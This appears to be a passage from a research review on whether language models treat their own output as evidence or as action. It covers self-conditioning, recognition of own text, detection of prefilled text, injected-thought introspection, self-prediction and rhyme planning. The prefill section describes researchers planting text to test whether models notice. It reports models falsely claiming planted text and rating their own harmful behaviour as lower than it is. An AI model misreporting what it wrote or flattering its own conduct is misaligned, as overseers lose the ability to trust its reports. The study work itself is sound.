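The model starts with a heart two times out of three. This is a mistake, because a model that imitates winners would always follow a first diamond with two more. It usually avoids starting with a diamond, the better opening, because players in its training data who did so usually failed to play the other two.

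Training the model on its own winning games also helps here, raising the chance that it starts with a diamond from one third to a half, then two thirds, then four fifths over successive rounds. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeating this training leads to the best possible strategy in any game of limited length, provided the model initially gives every move some probability. In an experiment with noughts and crosses, two rounds of this training raised a small model's average score against a random opponent from 0.71 to 0.83 when the model went first.

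### Large models and their own mistakes

Later experiments have looked for similar behaviour in larger language models, although none reproduces the prize-or-frog problem exactly. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked for a final answer. The second request either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". The first answer gave the model no new information about the city, so seeing it should have made no difference.

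Seeing its own first answer made a large difference to Gemma 3 12B, the model the researchers studied most closely. When that answer was hidden and the model received no advice, its average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy. When it could see the answer, it was overconfident by 21 percentage points and never changed its mind. However, it usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had substituted for its own on an easy question about which of two numbers was even, so it wasn't just copying.

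Although this effect looks like self-delusion, it disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. The model was influenced by its own answer, which is no evidence, but not by another model's, which is at least some. A network that treated every statement in its context as evidence would presumably have trusted both. A better explanation may be that the network writes a consistent character, since people who have given an answer tend to stand by it. This would also explain why models rate an answer as more likely to be correct when it is in the assistant's turn.

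In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's earlier mistakes affect its later answers. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. By editing the earlier turns, they controlled how many of the model's previous answers were wrong. They checked only whether the model had added the new number correctly, so a wrong total didn't automatically make the next answer count as wrong.

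The more errors the researchers planted in the earlier answers, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect when the earlier answers were all correct, but they also got worse when there were errors. The researchers call this self-conditioning. One would expect it of a network that continues a document, because someone who has made many mistakes will probably make more.

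Self-conditioning differs slightly from the delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe. In the menu conversation, the model treats its guess as reliable because the writers it learned from were well informed. In the running total, earlier errors suggest that the writer is careless, and the model continues as a careless writer would. In both cases, the model treats text in its own turns as evidence about a hidden fact, the menu in the first case and the writer's competence in the second.

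Qwen3 models that were trained with reinforcement learning and reasoned before answering were unaffected even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have turned the models towards succeeding at the task rather than continuing the context, or that the models may have worked on each turn afresh, since their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. The second explanation has some support, because removing the history also helped models that didn't reason. But asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't solve the problem, so reasoning alone isn't enough.

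Models can sometimes build on their own output reliably. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models from the same Qwen3 family kept a counter by writing it down and reading it back at every step. The counter stayed accurate where the running total had failed, probably because adding one is easier than looking up a number and adding it. The paper also cites work by Laban and colleagues in which models that went wrong in a conversation did not recover.

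In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 models on slot machine problems, giving them a history of choices and rewards in which one choice appeared repeatedly. The smallest model, with 2 billion weights, picked the most frequent choice 96% of the time, even when its rewards were low. The model with 27 billion weights did so only 14% of the time, though it tended to stick with the best option it had tried and leave others untested. Reinforcement learning on the small model's own attempts cut its preference for the repeated choice from 70% to 35% when that choice appeared no more than ten times, but the preference remained strong when there were many repetitions.

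The 27-billion-parameter model also had trouble choosing outputs for their consequences, even when it had correctly worked out which output would have the best ones. When asked to calculate which option a standard strategy recommended and then take that option, it calculated correctly 87% of the time. In those cases, it followed the recommendation only 21% of the time and usually took the best option among those it had already tried.

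Training by reward doesn't always make models explore more. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that models trained on slot-machine games did better overall than the original model, but settled on one machine sooner and were more likely to abandon the best one permanently. This early commitment resembles self-delusion, but it could also come from a reward that favours quick wins, so repeated choices don't by themselves show that a model treats its choices as evidence.

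### People believe their own words too

People also become more confident in something once they have said it. Kumaran and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants watched moving dots and decided which of two general directions the dots were moving in. When participants then estimated the exact direction, their estimates leaned towards their first answer. If treating one's own output as evidence ruled out acting, people would often not count as acting.

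This is a good objection to treating a single lapse as proof that a system only continues text, but it doesn't remove the distinction. People who pick a box at random don't normally become certain that it holds the prize. The body also seems to keep track of its own actions. Ortega and colleagues mention that the brain sends a copy of its muscle commands to the senses, so that people don't mistake their own movements for something from outside. This may be why people can't tickle themselves.

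Trusting one's own earlier words can also be reasonable. A person's judgement about the dots depended on what they saw, and they may remember the judgement better than the dots. A language model can be in the same position if it reads a file and writes down a setting from it, and the software then removes the file from the context. The model should trust its note, because the note depended on the file's contents.

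A system that treats its output as its own doing can therefore still use what it has written as evidence, but each statement is evidence only about what it depended on. The note about the file depended on the file, but the imitator chose a box at random. To tell such cases apart, a model would have to identify which words in its context are its own and whether it had a reason for them or was guessing.

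## Whether models recognise their own output

Recognising its own words would not reduce a pure predictor's loss in pre-training. It would be useful for a system that acts, because such a system should treat its own words as interventions and not as evidence. The essay *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* suggested that this recognition might become useful even for a predictor as language models write more of the text it learns from. The network might then start to recognise echoes of its own words as "that's me speaking".

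Experiments have tested for recognition by measuring whether a model's probabilities change when it reads its own text, and by asking the model whether it wrote a passage. A model can show recognition on one of these tests but not the other.

### What a text can reveal about its author

Suppose the word $w$ appears in the model's own turn. Let $p(w)$ be the probability the model gave to writing it there, and $q(w)$ the probability that someone planting a word would have chosen it. By Bayes' rule,

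$$\frac{P(\text{planted} \mid w)}{P(\text{own} \mid w)} = \frac{P(\text{planted})}{P(\text{own})} \times \frac{q(w)}{p(w)}$$

Suppose people plant a word half the time and pick it at random from a list of 50, so that $q(w) = 0.02$. If the model would have written the word with probability 0.0001, the odds are 200 to 1 that someone planted it. If the model would also have written it with probability 0.02, the word is no evidence of whether someone planted it.

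Small differences add up over a longer passage. If each planted token shifts the logarithm of the odds that the passage was planted by 0.1 nats on average, 50 tokens multiply those odds by about 150. A network has half of what this calculation needs, since it computes $p$ at every position whether or not the software samples from it. But no model could detect, from the text alone, a planted passage that is exactly what it would have written. For a model, recognising its own output therefore largely means noticing when a text differs from what it would have written.

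### Confidence on a model's own text

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for recognition in the entropy of models' next-token probabilities. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web pages. If there were only two possible tokens, an entropy of 0.02 nats would mean one had a probability of about 99.7%. An entropy of 1.74 nats corresponds to a choice between five or six equally likely tokens.

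Web pages differ from chat answers in subject, style and format as well as authorship, so this comparison is weak evidence about recognition. A better comparison used five chat models from different developers (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi). Each answered the same 20 questions, such as "What causes earthquakes?", and then read all five sets of answers as if they were its own turns. Every model had lower average entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. Differences in how predictable the answers were would not alone explain this, because all five models should then have had their lowest entropy on the same model's answers.

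Llama also read the five sets of answers in the user's turn and with no chat markers. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers in every format, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn. The base version of Llama showed no such gap on the same texts, and the format affected it only modestly. But the Llama answers came from the chat version, so this did not test whether the base model recognises its own writing.

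The advantage depends on model size. G. and Lindsey repeated the test with chat models of about 2, 8, 30 and 70 billion weights. The difference in a model's entropy between its own text and other models' text was close to zero for the smallest models and 0.1 to 0.4 nats for the largest. According to the paper's abstract, entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text across sizes, but that cannot be true of this comparison because the smallest models showed almost no difference.

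### What each stage of training adds

The developers of OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion weights, released versions from each stage of its training. G. and Lindsey had each version read text it had generated itself, along with the other models' answers:

| Version | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn or without chat markers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Almost no difference | Almost no difference |
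| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower entropy on own text | Higher entropy on own text |
| After preference training | Lower on own text | Lower on own text |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the gap widening most here |

Supervised fine-tuning thus produced an effect that depended on the markers of the assistant's turn, and preference training extended it to other places.

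Supervised fine-tuning and this kind of preference training were enough to produce the effect. Both use text collected beforehand, so the effect doesn't require a network to train on its own output, as it does in reinforcement learning. The cause may be that developers train only on the assistant's turns, or that they select good answers instead of taking whatever text exists. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts might still add something that this test doesn't measure.

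The comparison with the base version is also not entirely fair, because the base version was tested on its own text alongside answers from chat models. Those answers tend to be less varied than a base model's text, and so easier for any network to predict, which could hide a small advantage the base version has on its own text.

The effect also appears when models play characters other than the default Assistant. When the researchers told all five models to write as a pirate or as a scientist, each still had its lowest entropy on its own text. They also had Llama write as eight different characters and then read each text while playing each character. Entropy was lowest when the two characters matched, and lowest of all when both were the default Assistant. Reading another model's text raised entropy by an amount that varied from model to model.

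### Whether familiarity explains the effect

The model may have no information about who wrote a text and may just be more confident when the text is familiar. Its own text is the most familiar to it, so it would appear to recognise its own output.

G. and Lindsey found a mechanism that partly supports this explanation. The surprise of a token is $S = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. Suppose a model gives "large" a probability of 0.9 and "big" a probability of 0.1. If the software samples from these probabilities, the average surprise is

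$$-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.33$$

Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another a probability of 0.1, and its surprise at a word is the negative log of that word's probability. If the text is sampled from the model's own probabilities, the average surprise is 0.33 nats, which is the entropy of its predictions. If the text comes from a writer who uses each word half the time, the average surprise is 1.20 nats. The average surprise of a model's own text is therefore close to the entropy of its predictions, while another writer's text is often more surprising.

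To see how surprise affects confidence, the researchers added a single token to a fixed context and compared the entropy before, $H$, with the entropy at the next position, $H'$. By choosing more or less probable tokens, they could vary the surprise while the context stayed the same. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

The number $a$ measures how strongly the entropy changes when a token is more or less surprising than expected, and $\beta$ is the change when the token is exactly as surprising as expected. $a$ was similar for the base model on web text, the chat model on web text and the chat model in a conversation, so the basic reaction to surprise is already present after pre-training. This reaction also explains why the base model's entropy fell as it generated text at low temperatures, where the software picks unsurprising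 tokens more often. At a temperature of 1, its entropy stayed about the same.

However, $\beta$ was strongly negative in conversations and close to zero in the other two cases. The chat model became more confident even when a token was no less surprising than expected, so surprise alone doesn't explain the result. A simpler explanation than recognition is still possible. The researchers took the chat measurements at the start of an answer, where the first word may determine more about what follows than a word in the middle of a web page does.

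They also found that Llama's internal representation of surprise affects its confidence. Shifting Llama's internal activity in the direction that represented high surprise raised its output entropy, and shifting it in the opposite direction lowered it. Llama's internal activity also represented its output entropy, but changing that representation had almost no effect on the output.

Another result is harder to explain by familiarity alone. The researchers gave the same chat model conversations in the same format, some with its own answers and some with answers from a much smaller Qwen model. The network represented surprise and entropy along almost unrelated directions in the two cases. If the model's own text were only less surprising, one would expect the directions to stay the same and only the amounts of surprise and entropy to change. But the smaller model's answers may also have differed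 in quality, so the network could have been separating good answers from poor ones.

Familiarity and recognition also overlap, because how probable a text was for the model is itself evidence of who wrote it, as the calculation with planted words showed. The question is whether the network uses that evidence to process its own words differently or just becomes more confident after any predictable text. One could test this by giving a model passages by other writers that are exactly as predictable to it as its own. If its entropy were the same on both, familiarity would be enough to explain the model's confidence.

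An actor can reasonably be confident about what it will write next, because it decides that, but this gives it no reason to be confident about the world. Lower entropy is therefore not always desirable in a model that recognises its own actions. In the game with the prize and the frog, the deluded imitator's prediction of what is in the box has an entropy of zero, while the correct prediction has an entropy of 0.69 nats. The experiments on entropy don't distinguish a model's confidence about its own output from its confidence about the world.

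### Choosing a topic before writing

A model that decides what to write might choose a topic before writing its first word. G. and Lindsey tested this with requests that leave the topic open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". They sampled 50 answers to each of eight such requests. For all eight, the chat version of Llama covered fewer topics than the base version and gave its most common topic more often.

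A narrow range of topics does not prove that a model chooses its topic early, because it could strongly prefer pizza and still choose only when it reaches the word. The researchers therefore tested what happens when someone else chooses the topic. They started the model's answer with a few words such as "Haggis is", after either the open request or a matching request to describe haggis. They took these words from Llama's own answer to the second request, so the style was Llama's own.

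In all eight cases, the chat model's later text had higher entropy when the planted opening followed the open request. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because the opening narrowed down a question with many possible answers. A planted topic should have this effect on a network that has not already settled on one, but the chat model behaved more as if the opening had interrupted an answer it was about to give.

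They then asked the chat model directly whether it had written the beginning of its answer. In a system message, they told it there was a 50% chance that researchers had written it, and asked it to finish with a verdict. The network caches intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, and uses them when it processes later tokens. To find out what the verdict depended on, the researchers replaced the cached results for the user's request with those from the paired request, leaving the text unchanged.

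This could flip the verdict either way:

- The model chose a food freely and would normally have reported that nobody had planted the opening. With the cached results for the haggis request in place, it reported that someone had. The researchers could produce this error in all eight cases, although the moment at which they had to make the replacement varied.
- The researchers planted the haggis opening after the open request, and the model detected it. With the cached results for the haggis request in place, it no longer did. Across the five cases in which it had reliably detected short openings, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01, except for the chemical element, where it was still 0.16.

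The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began to analyse it, so the model seems to compare the answer with the stored results only when it needs to give a verdict. This comparison doesn't use the representation of surprise that affects entropy. The verdict stayed the same when the researchers applied only the part of the change along the directions for surprise and entropy, and the rest of the change was enough to flip it.

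G. and Lindsey interpret the stored results as the model's intention. But the replacement changed everything the network had stored about the request, including what the user wanted. An answer about pizza looks out of place after a request to describe haggis, whether or not the model intended to write about haggis. The experiment shows that the verdict depends on how the answer fits the stored request, but it doesn't show that the network had stored a choice of food.

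A model's stated reasons for its verdict may also not be the real ones. In one published example, Llama correctly reported that someone else had written the opening of its answer about a colour, citing a phrase that seemed more poetic than usual. The cache experiment suggests that a mismatch between the request and the topic can determine such verdicts even when the style is unchanged.

### The planted word "bread"

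*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested more directly whether a model uses its earlier internal activity to decide if it meant to write something. The model, Claude Opus 4.1 in the main example, read an ordinary sentence and had to name the word that came to mind. Lindsey supplied an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident.

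Lindsey then repeated the test after adding a representation of bread to the model's internal activity while it read the sentence. Lindsey computed this representation, called a concept vector, by taking the activity produced by the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activity for many other words. With this change, the model accepted "bread" as its own answer and often made up a reason why the sentence had made it think of bread.

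Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words with several controls. Adding the concept of a different word didn't have the same effect, so a general disturbance was not enough to produce it. Adding the concept of bread after the planted word, while the model read the question about whether it had meant that word, didn't work either. The model could still copy the original sentence, which suggests that the change had not simply replaced what the model read. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, though many of the other Claude models showed it to some degree.

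The visible text was the same in both conditions, so the model does not judge from that alone. It might have checked "bread" against a stored prediction of its answer, or it might have worked out afresh what the sentence would have brought to mind, using a stored reading of the sentence that now included bread. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between these two. In either case, the model had no record of which word the software had sampled, so a false trace was enough to make it claim someone else's word.

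The success rate often quoted from this work, about 20%, comes from a different test, in which Lindsey told the models that a researcher might insert a "thought" into their activity and asked whether they noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 reported an inserted concept and named it correctly, before its own text could have given the concept away, in about 20% of attempts. In 100 attempts with nothing inserted, none of the ordinary Claude models claimed to notice anything. Base models often claimed to notice a thought when there was none, and none had a success rate higher than its rate of false claims.

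Models probably use different mechanisms to recognise their own output and to report inserted thoughts. In Opus 4.1, Lindsey's changes to the network's activity had the most effect on whether the model accepted "bread" when he made them slightly more than halfway through the layers. Changes about two thirds of the way through worked best for reporting inserted thoughts but had no effect on whether the model accepted "bread".

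### Preference training and reports of inserted thoughts

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested OLMo-3.1-32B's ability to report inserted thoughts at different stages of its training. It measured how often the model reported a thought when one had been inserted, minus how often it did so when none had. After supervised fine-tuning, the difference was −11.5 percentage points, so the model reported thoughts more often when none had been inserted. After preference training, the difference was +9.8 points.

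To find out which part of preference training mattered, the researchers gave the supervised model further training on 5,000 pairs of answers, each with a preferred and a rejected one:

| Further training | Difference in reports, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Preferred answers compared with rejected ones | +14.4 |
| The same pairs, shuffled | +0.6 |
| Preferred answers only, with the usual next-token loss | −13.5 |
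| The same pairs, with the preference reversed | −21.8 |

The model had to learn from the contrast between good answers and worse ones, not from the good answers alone. The subject of the pairs mattered little, since training on any single subject produced the ability to some extent. Nobody had trained the model to report inserted thoughts.

In another model, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers found a group of internal features that make the model answer "no" by default, and a second group that responds to unusual activity and suppresses the first. The base model lacked this circuit. Post-training also seems to hide some of Gemma's ability. When the researchers removed the direction in its activity responsible for refusing requests, the rate at which it reported inserted thoughts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while the rate of false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%.

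Preference training thus seems to matter more for these reports than for the entropy effect, which had already appeared in OLMo-3's assistant turn after supervised fine-tuning. This fits the finding that a model's confidence and its reports about prefills rely on different mechanisms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested only inserted activity, so it doesn't show that preference training also teaches models to recognise planted text.

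### Noticing something without knowing what

A model can detect something unusual and still misidentify it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test of inserted thoughts with 821 concepts in two large open models. Qwen3-235B reported a thought in 53.9% of its coherent answers at the best layer, but it identified the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. About three quarters of its wrong identifications were "apple", whatever the researchers had inserted.

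Lederman and Mahowald also tried planting the concept as a visible word early in the conversation, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread" where it would normally have said "Ok". When they inserted nothing, neither model ever took this word as a sign of an inserted thought. When they did insert the concept, the planted word made the models much better at naming it but only slightly better at noticing it. They conclude that the models detect a disturbance internally and then guess its content from whatever else is available. They compare this to the well-known psychological theory that people often make up explanations for their own behaviour.

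Others doubt that the models detect anything. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) argues that inserting a concept may simply make a model more likely to say "yes". Lindsey had checked for this with 20 unrelated questions whose answer was "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and found no increase in "yes" answers. But Lederman and Mahowald used controls closer to the original question, and in one setting Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. It still reported inserted thoughts more often than that, but in many layers it was just as likely to say that a different model had received one.

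The results also depend heavily on the set-up. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 attempts. Lederman and Mahowald searched many layers and strengths with the same model and found that it reported a thought in up to 31.7% of its coherent answers and named it correctly in up to 12.9%. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), inserting a concept into the cache from earlier in a conversation had almost no effect on a model's answers by default. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might detect such a change, the model detected it 39.9% of the time, with 0.8% false reports. *Introspection or entropy?* questions whether open models that pass such tests are introspecting at all, and a reader of the failed replication thought its results pointed to shifts in entropy and to the concept leaking into the output.

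These doubts apply less to the bread experiment, where the added concept changed the answer only if it matched the planted word and came before that word. A general tendency to say "yes" would not depend on which concept was added or when.

### Detecting planted text in practice

Safety researchers often plant text in a model's turn to see how it continues, so they need to know whether the model notices. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) began with trivial choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings, then planted text arguing for the other option. When they asked afterwards whether someone had inserted text, Claude Opus 4.5 detected it in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where they had put it, and never reported inserted text when there was none.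 With stronger hints, it detected text planted in its reasoning up to 95% of the time.

A model can also depart from the planted text without identifying it as foreign. In 28% of cases where the text was a complete earlier answer, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without reporting tampering. When the researchers planted the first words of its answer, it more often did the opposite, reporting the tampering but going along with the planted preference. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models reported planted text, and an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether they resisted it.

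In longer tasks, models often judged by clues that had little to do with authorship. Some were more likely to identify an attempt at fixing a software bug as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything in that test, including most of its own successful fixes. A software fault also left hidden tags in messages written by GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags when explaining its judgments, and removing them changed how often it denied writing the messages.

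Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of planted histories in which an assistant had behaved very badly. The researchers had no examples of Opus 4.5 really behaving that way for comparison, so this may reflect a judgement about bad behaviour rather than recognition of its own output. In another test, Opus 4.6 was fairly good at telling original assistant turns from replacements. All the models saw the same conversations from public collections, so neither the original turns nor the replacements were their own, and the test measured whether a turn fits its conversation.

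Models rarely mention planted text unless someone asks. When Wang and colleagues told 14 models only to continue a conversation in which a turn had been replaced, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned the replacement. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) found in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* that open models often claim they intended planted text.

Ackerman and Panickssery found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B could reliably tell its own writing from people's, while the base version could not. They suggest that the chat version learned during post-training what its own output looks like. If so, it would be recognising the text by its style, without needing any memory of having written it.

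### Predicting one's own behaviour

A system that treats its output as its own doing might also be expected to know what it tends to do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on nine sets of tasks, including whether models give in to pressure, lie or break rules. For example, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each subject, and asked the model to predict those rates. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a constant guess:

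| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| A description of the situation, asking about the model itself | 0.04 |
| The same description, asking about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's own record in similar situations | 0.19 |
| The exact test questions, asking about the model itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions, asking about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves from the exact questions | 0.35 |
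| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models predicted their own behaviour no more accurately when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. A model's predictions also fitted other models (correlation 0.25) almost as well as they fitted the model that made them (0.27). Models did give more favourable answers about themselves. When given only a description, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Larger models predicted AI behaviour somewhat better in some tests, but showed no clear gain in knowledge specific to themselves.

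The models failed to recognise their own habits even though they do not all behave alike. In tasks where a model works as a customer service agent under a company's rules, most of the variation that the researchers could measure reliably was specific to each model. Blandfort and Pawar think that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text about them, and that neither pre-training nor preference training rewards a model for tracking its own habits.

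Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found some evidence to the contrary. Their tasks included asking models to predict, without reasoning first, a particular word of their own answer or their eventual decision in an ethical dilemma. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). This doesn't necessarily require access to their own internal states. Lindsey cites work by Song and colleagues, who argue that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that each model is most similar to itself.

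The two results may be compatible, because the tasks require different information. A network may already represent its next few words or its likely choice while it reads a prompt, so it could learn to report them. But a rate across hundreds of conversations is not stored anywhere the network could read it during a single conversation. Recognising a planted word requires only the first kind of information, so a model could do that well and still estimate its own habits poorly.

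Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach models about themselves by fine-tuning them on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in the records, but the improvement did not generalise broadly to other behaviour. The training changed how the models behaved, so their new self-descriptions partly matched their behaviour before training.

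## Planning ahead and pursuing goals

Choosing an output for its consequences involves looking ahead to later words in the same output or later steps in a task. Researchers have found evidence that language models do both. But people plan their sentences and pursue goals, so a network that only predicted human text might look ahead too.

### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, its internal activity already contained a component that seemed to stand for "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed this component, the line ended in another rhyme, such as "habit", much more often. When they added a component for "green", which doesn't rhyme, the model used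 that word instead.

The earlier words also changed. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison to a starving animal.

Researchers distinguish two parts of such planning. In forward planning, the network represents a word before writing it, and this representation causes it to write the word later. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the planned word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of "The capital of Texas is Austin". A network may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and may need that representation to write "Austin" later. But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so this is not backward planning.

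The couplet about the carrot shows both parts. However, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the Plan?* that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from one model that outsiders can't inspect.

### Rhymes in open models

Maar and colleagues ran simpler tests on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. To change a rhyme, for example from "-ing" to "-ight", they computed a vector much as persona vectors are computed and added it to the network's activity at one token at the end of the first line. Without this change, Gemma 2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With it, the model wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The new rhyme appeared about as often as the natural one had, except in the models that were worst at rhyming.

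To look for backward planning, researchers removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then had the model supply a new last word. For example, "And stood for years, enduring every" came from a couplet whose first line ended in "brick". If the earlier words in the second line lead towards the rhyme, the model should supply a word that rhymes with "brick", such as "trick", more often than chance, even though "brick" is no longer in the context. All the models did this.

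They found the same pattern in answers to questions. When they changed the models' activity at the end of a question to turn the answer from "eye" to "heart", the models also wrote "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun.

These results have a simpler explanation than planning. In most of the models, changing the activity worked only at the last word of the first line, which sets the rhyme. This may amount to changing the network's input, and later positions could then look up the rhyme when needed.

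Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights start the second line of a rhyming couplet with little preparation. Near the end of that line, features that indicate the end of a line of poetry become active, and the network retrieves the rhyme sound from the first line.

They also tested whether the earlier words of the second line prepare for the rhyme. They steered the model towards a new rhyme, which the largest model produced about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. Then they removed the last word and had the model complete the line again, still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme no more often after the words it had written while steered than after the words of its original line. The models thus planned the rhyme in advance, but did not clearly choose the earlier words to lead up to it.

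Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen models and found some backward planning in all of them. Their results may differ from Hanna and Ameisen's because the tests differed. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the words of the second line could point to a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer the model, so a small contribution from the other words would have been hard to see. Together, the results suggest that the wording of Qwen's lines slightly favours their rhymes, but not that the models plan a whole line the way Claude seems to.

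Qwen models do plan over very short distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an", because the word after it is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the model with 14 billion weights reliably chose "an" where it was needed. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for "accountant", the models chose "an" less often. When they made these features five times stronger in cases where a model had failed, it chose "an" much more often. The same kind of planning appeared in "there is 1 dog left", where the network is much less likely to be treating the phrase as a single long word, as it might with "an accountant".

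### Information that the network doesn't use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether networks use the information at the line break. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict the word that would end the second line. Probes at the line break outperformed those at the first word of the second line, and the advantage grew with model size. In Gemma 3 it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion weights to 38 at 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, only the largest models had a clear advantage. The result is specific to couplets, because on ordinary text, probes predicted a word eight positions ahead barely better than guessing common words would.

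Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. In every other model it had almost no effect, even in a Llama model with 70 billion weights, although the probes could detect the rhyme there. The rhyme in those models still depended on the last word of the first line. The figure for Gemma comes from only five pairs of prompts, with success rates between 40% and 90%, but the contrast with the other models is large.

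Probes can also predict features of a whole reply before its first token. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activity of models with 7 or 8 billion weights, recorded after the prompt but before the reply began. The probes could predict roughly how long the reply would be, how many steps a mathematical solution would take, which animal would appear in a story and which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. They worked on both tuned and base models, but less accurately on base models, especially for length and number of steps.

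The probes that predicted the story's animal and whether an answer would be correct did best at the start of a reply, worse in the middle and better again towards the end. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that a model begins with an outline, then attends to local details. Models asked directly to predict the length of their replies did much worse than the probes.

Hanna and Ameisen object that a successful prediction doesn't show a plan. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but nobody would call that planning. Much about a reply can also be guessed from the prompt alone, such as that a request for a detailed essay will get a longer answer than "What is the capital of Peru?" And because Dong and colleagues used greedy decoding, the prompt fully determined each reply, so a sufficiently powerful probe could in principle have predicted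 everything about it. Their probes were small, which suggests that the information is easy to read, but not that the network uses it to write.

Experiments with misleading hints provide evidence that the end of a reply can shape its middle. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models biased towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning that justified it. The wrong answer must have influenced the reasoning before the models stated that answer in the reply. But the network could have used the hint in its context throughout, much as it uses the last word of a first line.

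### Whether planning counts against continuation

Predicting a poet's text also requires looking ahead. Suppose that poets who begin with the line about the carrot aim for "rabbit" 60% of the time and "habit" 40% of the time. After "His hunger was", suppose that the next word is "like" with probability 0.5 if the poet is aiming for "rabbit" and 0.1 if the poet is aiming for "habit". The probability of "like" is then

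$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.34$$

A network that ignored the possible rhymes would have no good way to calculate this number. If someone suppressed "rabbit" inside the network, the probability would fall to 0.1 and the network would write a different line, as Claude did. We should therefore expect a network that is very good at continuing text to plan both forward and backward.

A predictor still differs from a poet in that it spreads its probability over several rhymes instead of picking one. Once the software has sampled "like", the predictor's probability for "rabbit" rises to 0.30/0.34, or about 88%, but only because the software happened to pick that word. The network's state at the line break is the same in every run, so if the model ends the line with "rabbit" in 60 of 100 samples and "habit" in the other 40, the rhyme had not been settled at the line break.

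If a model wrote "rabbit" 99% of the time while poets wrote it 60% of the time, its output would no longer match what poets write, and its early representation of the word would look more like a decision. Chat models tend to choose the same topic each time they get an open request, which fits this pattern. The rhyme studies didn't compare models' choices with people's in this way.

The differences between base and instruction-tuned models provide only weak evidence. Maar and colleagues found signs of planning in base models, whose outputs are the best examples of continuation in the predictive sense. The signs were stronger after instruction tuning, but the tuned models also rhymed better.

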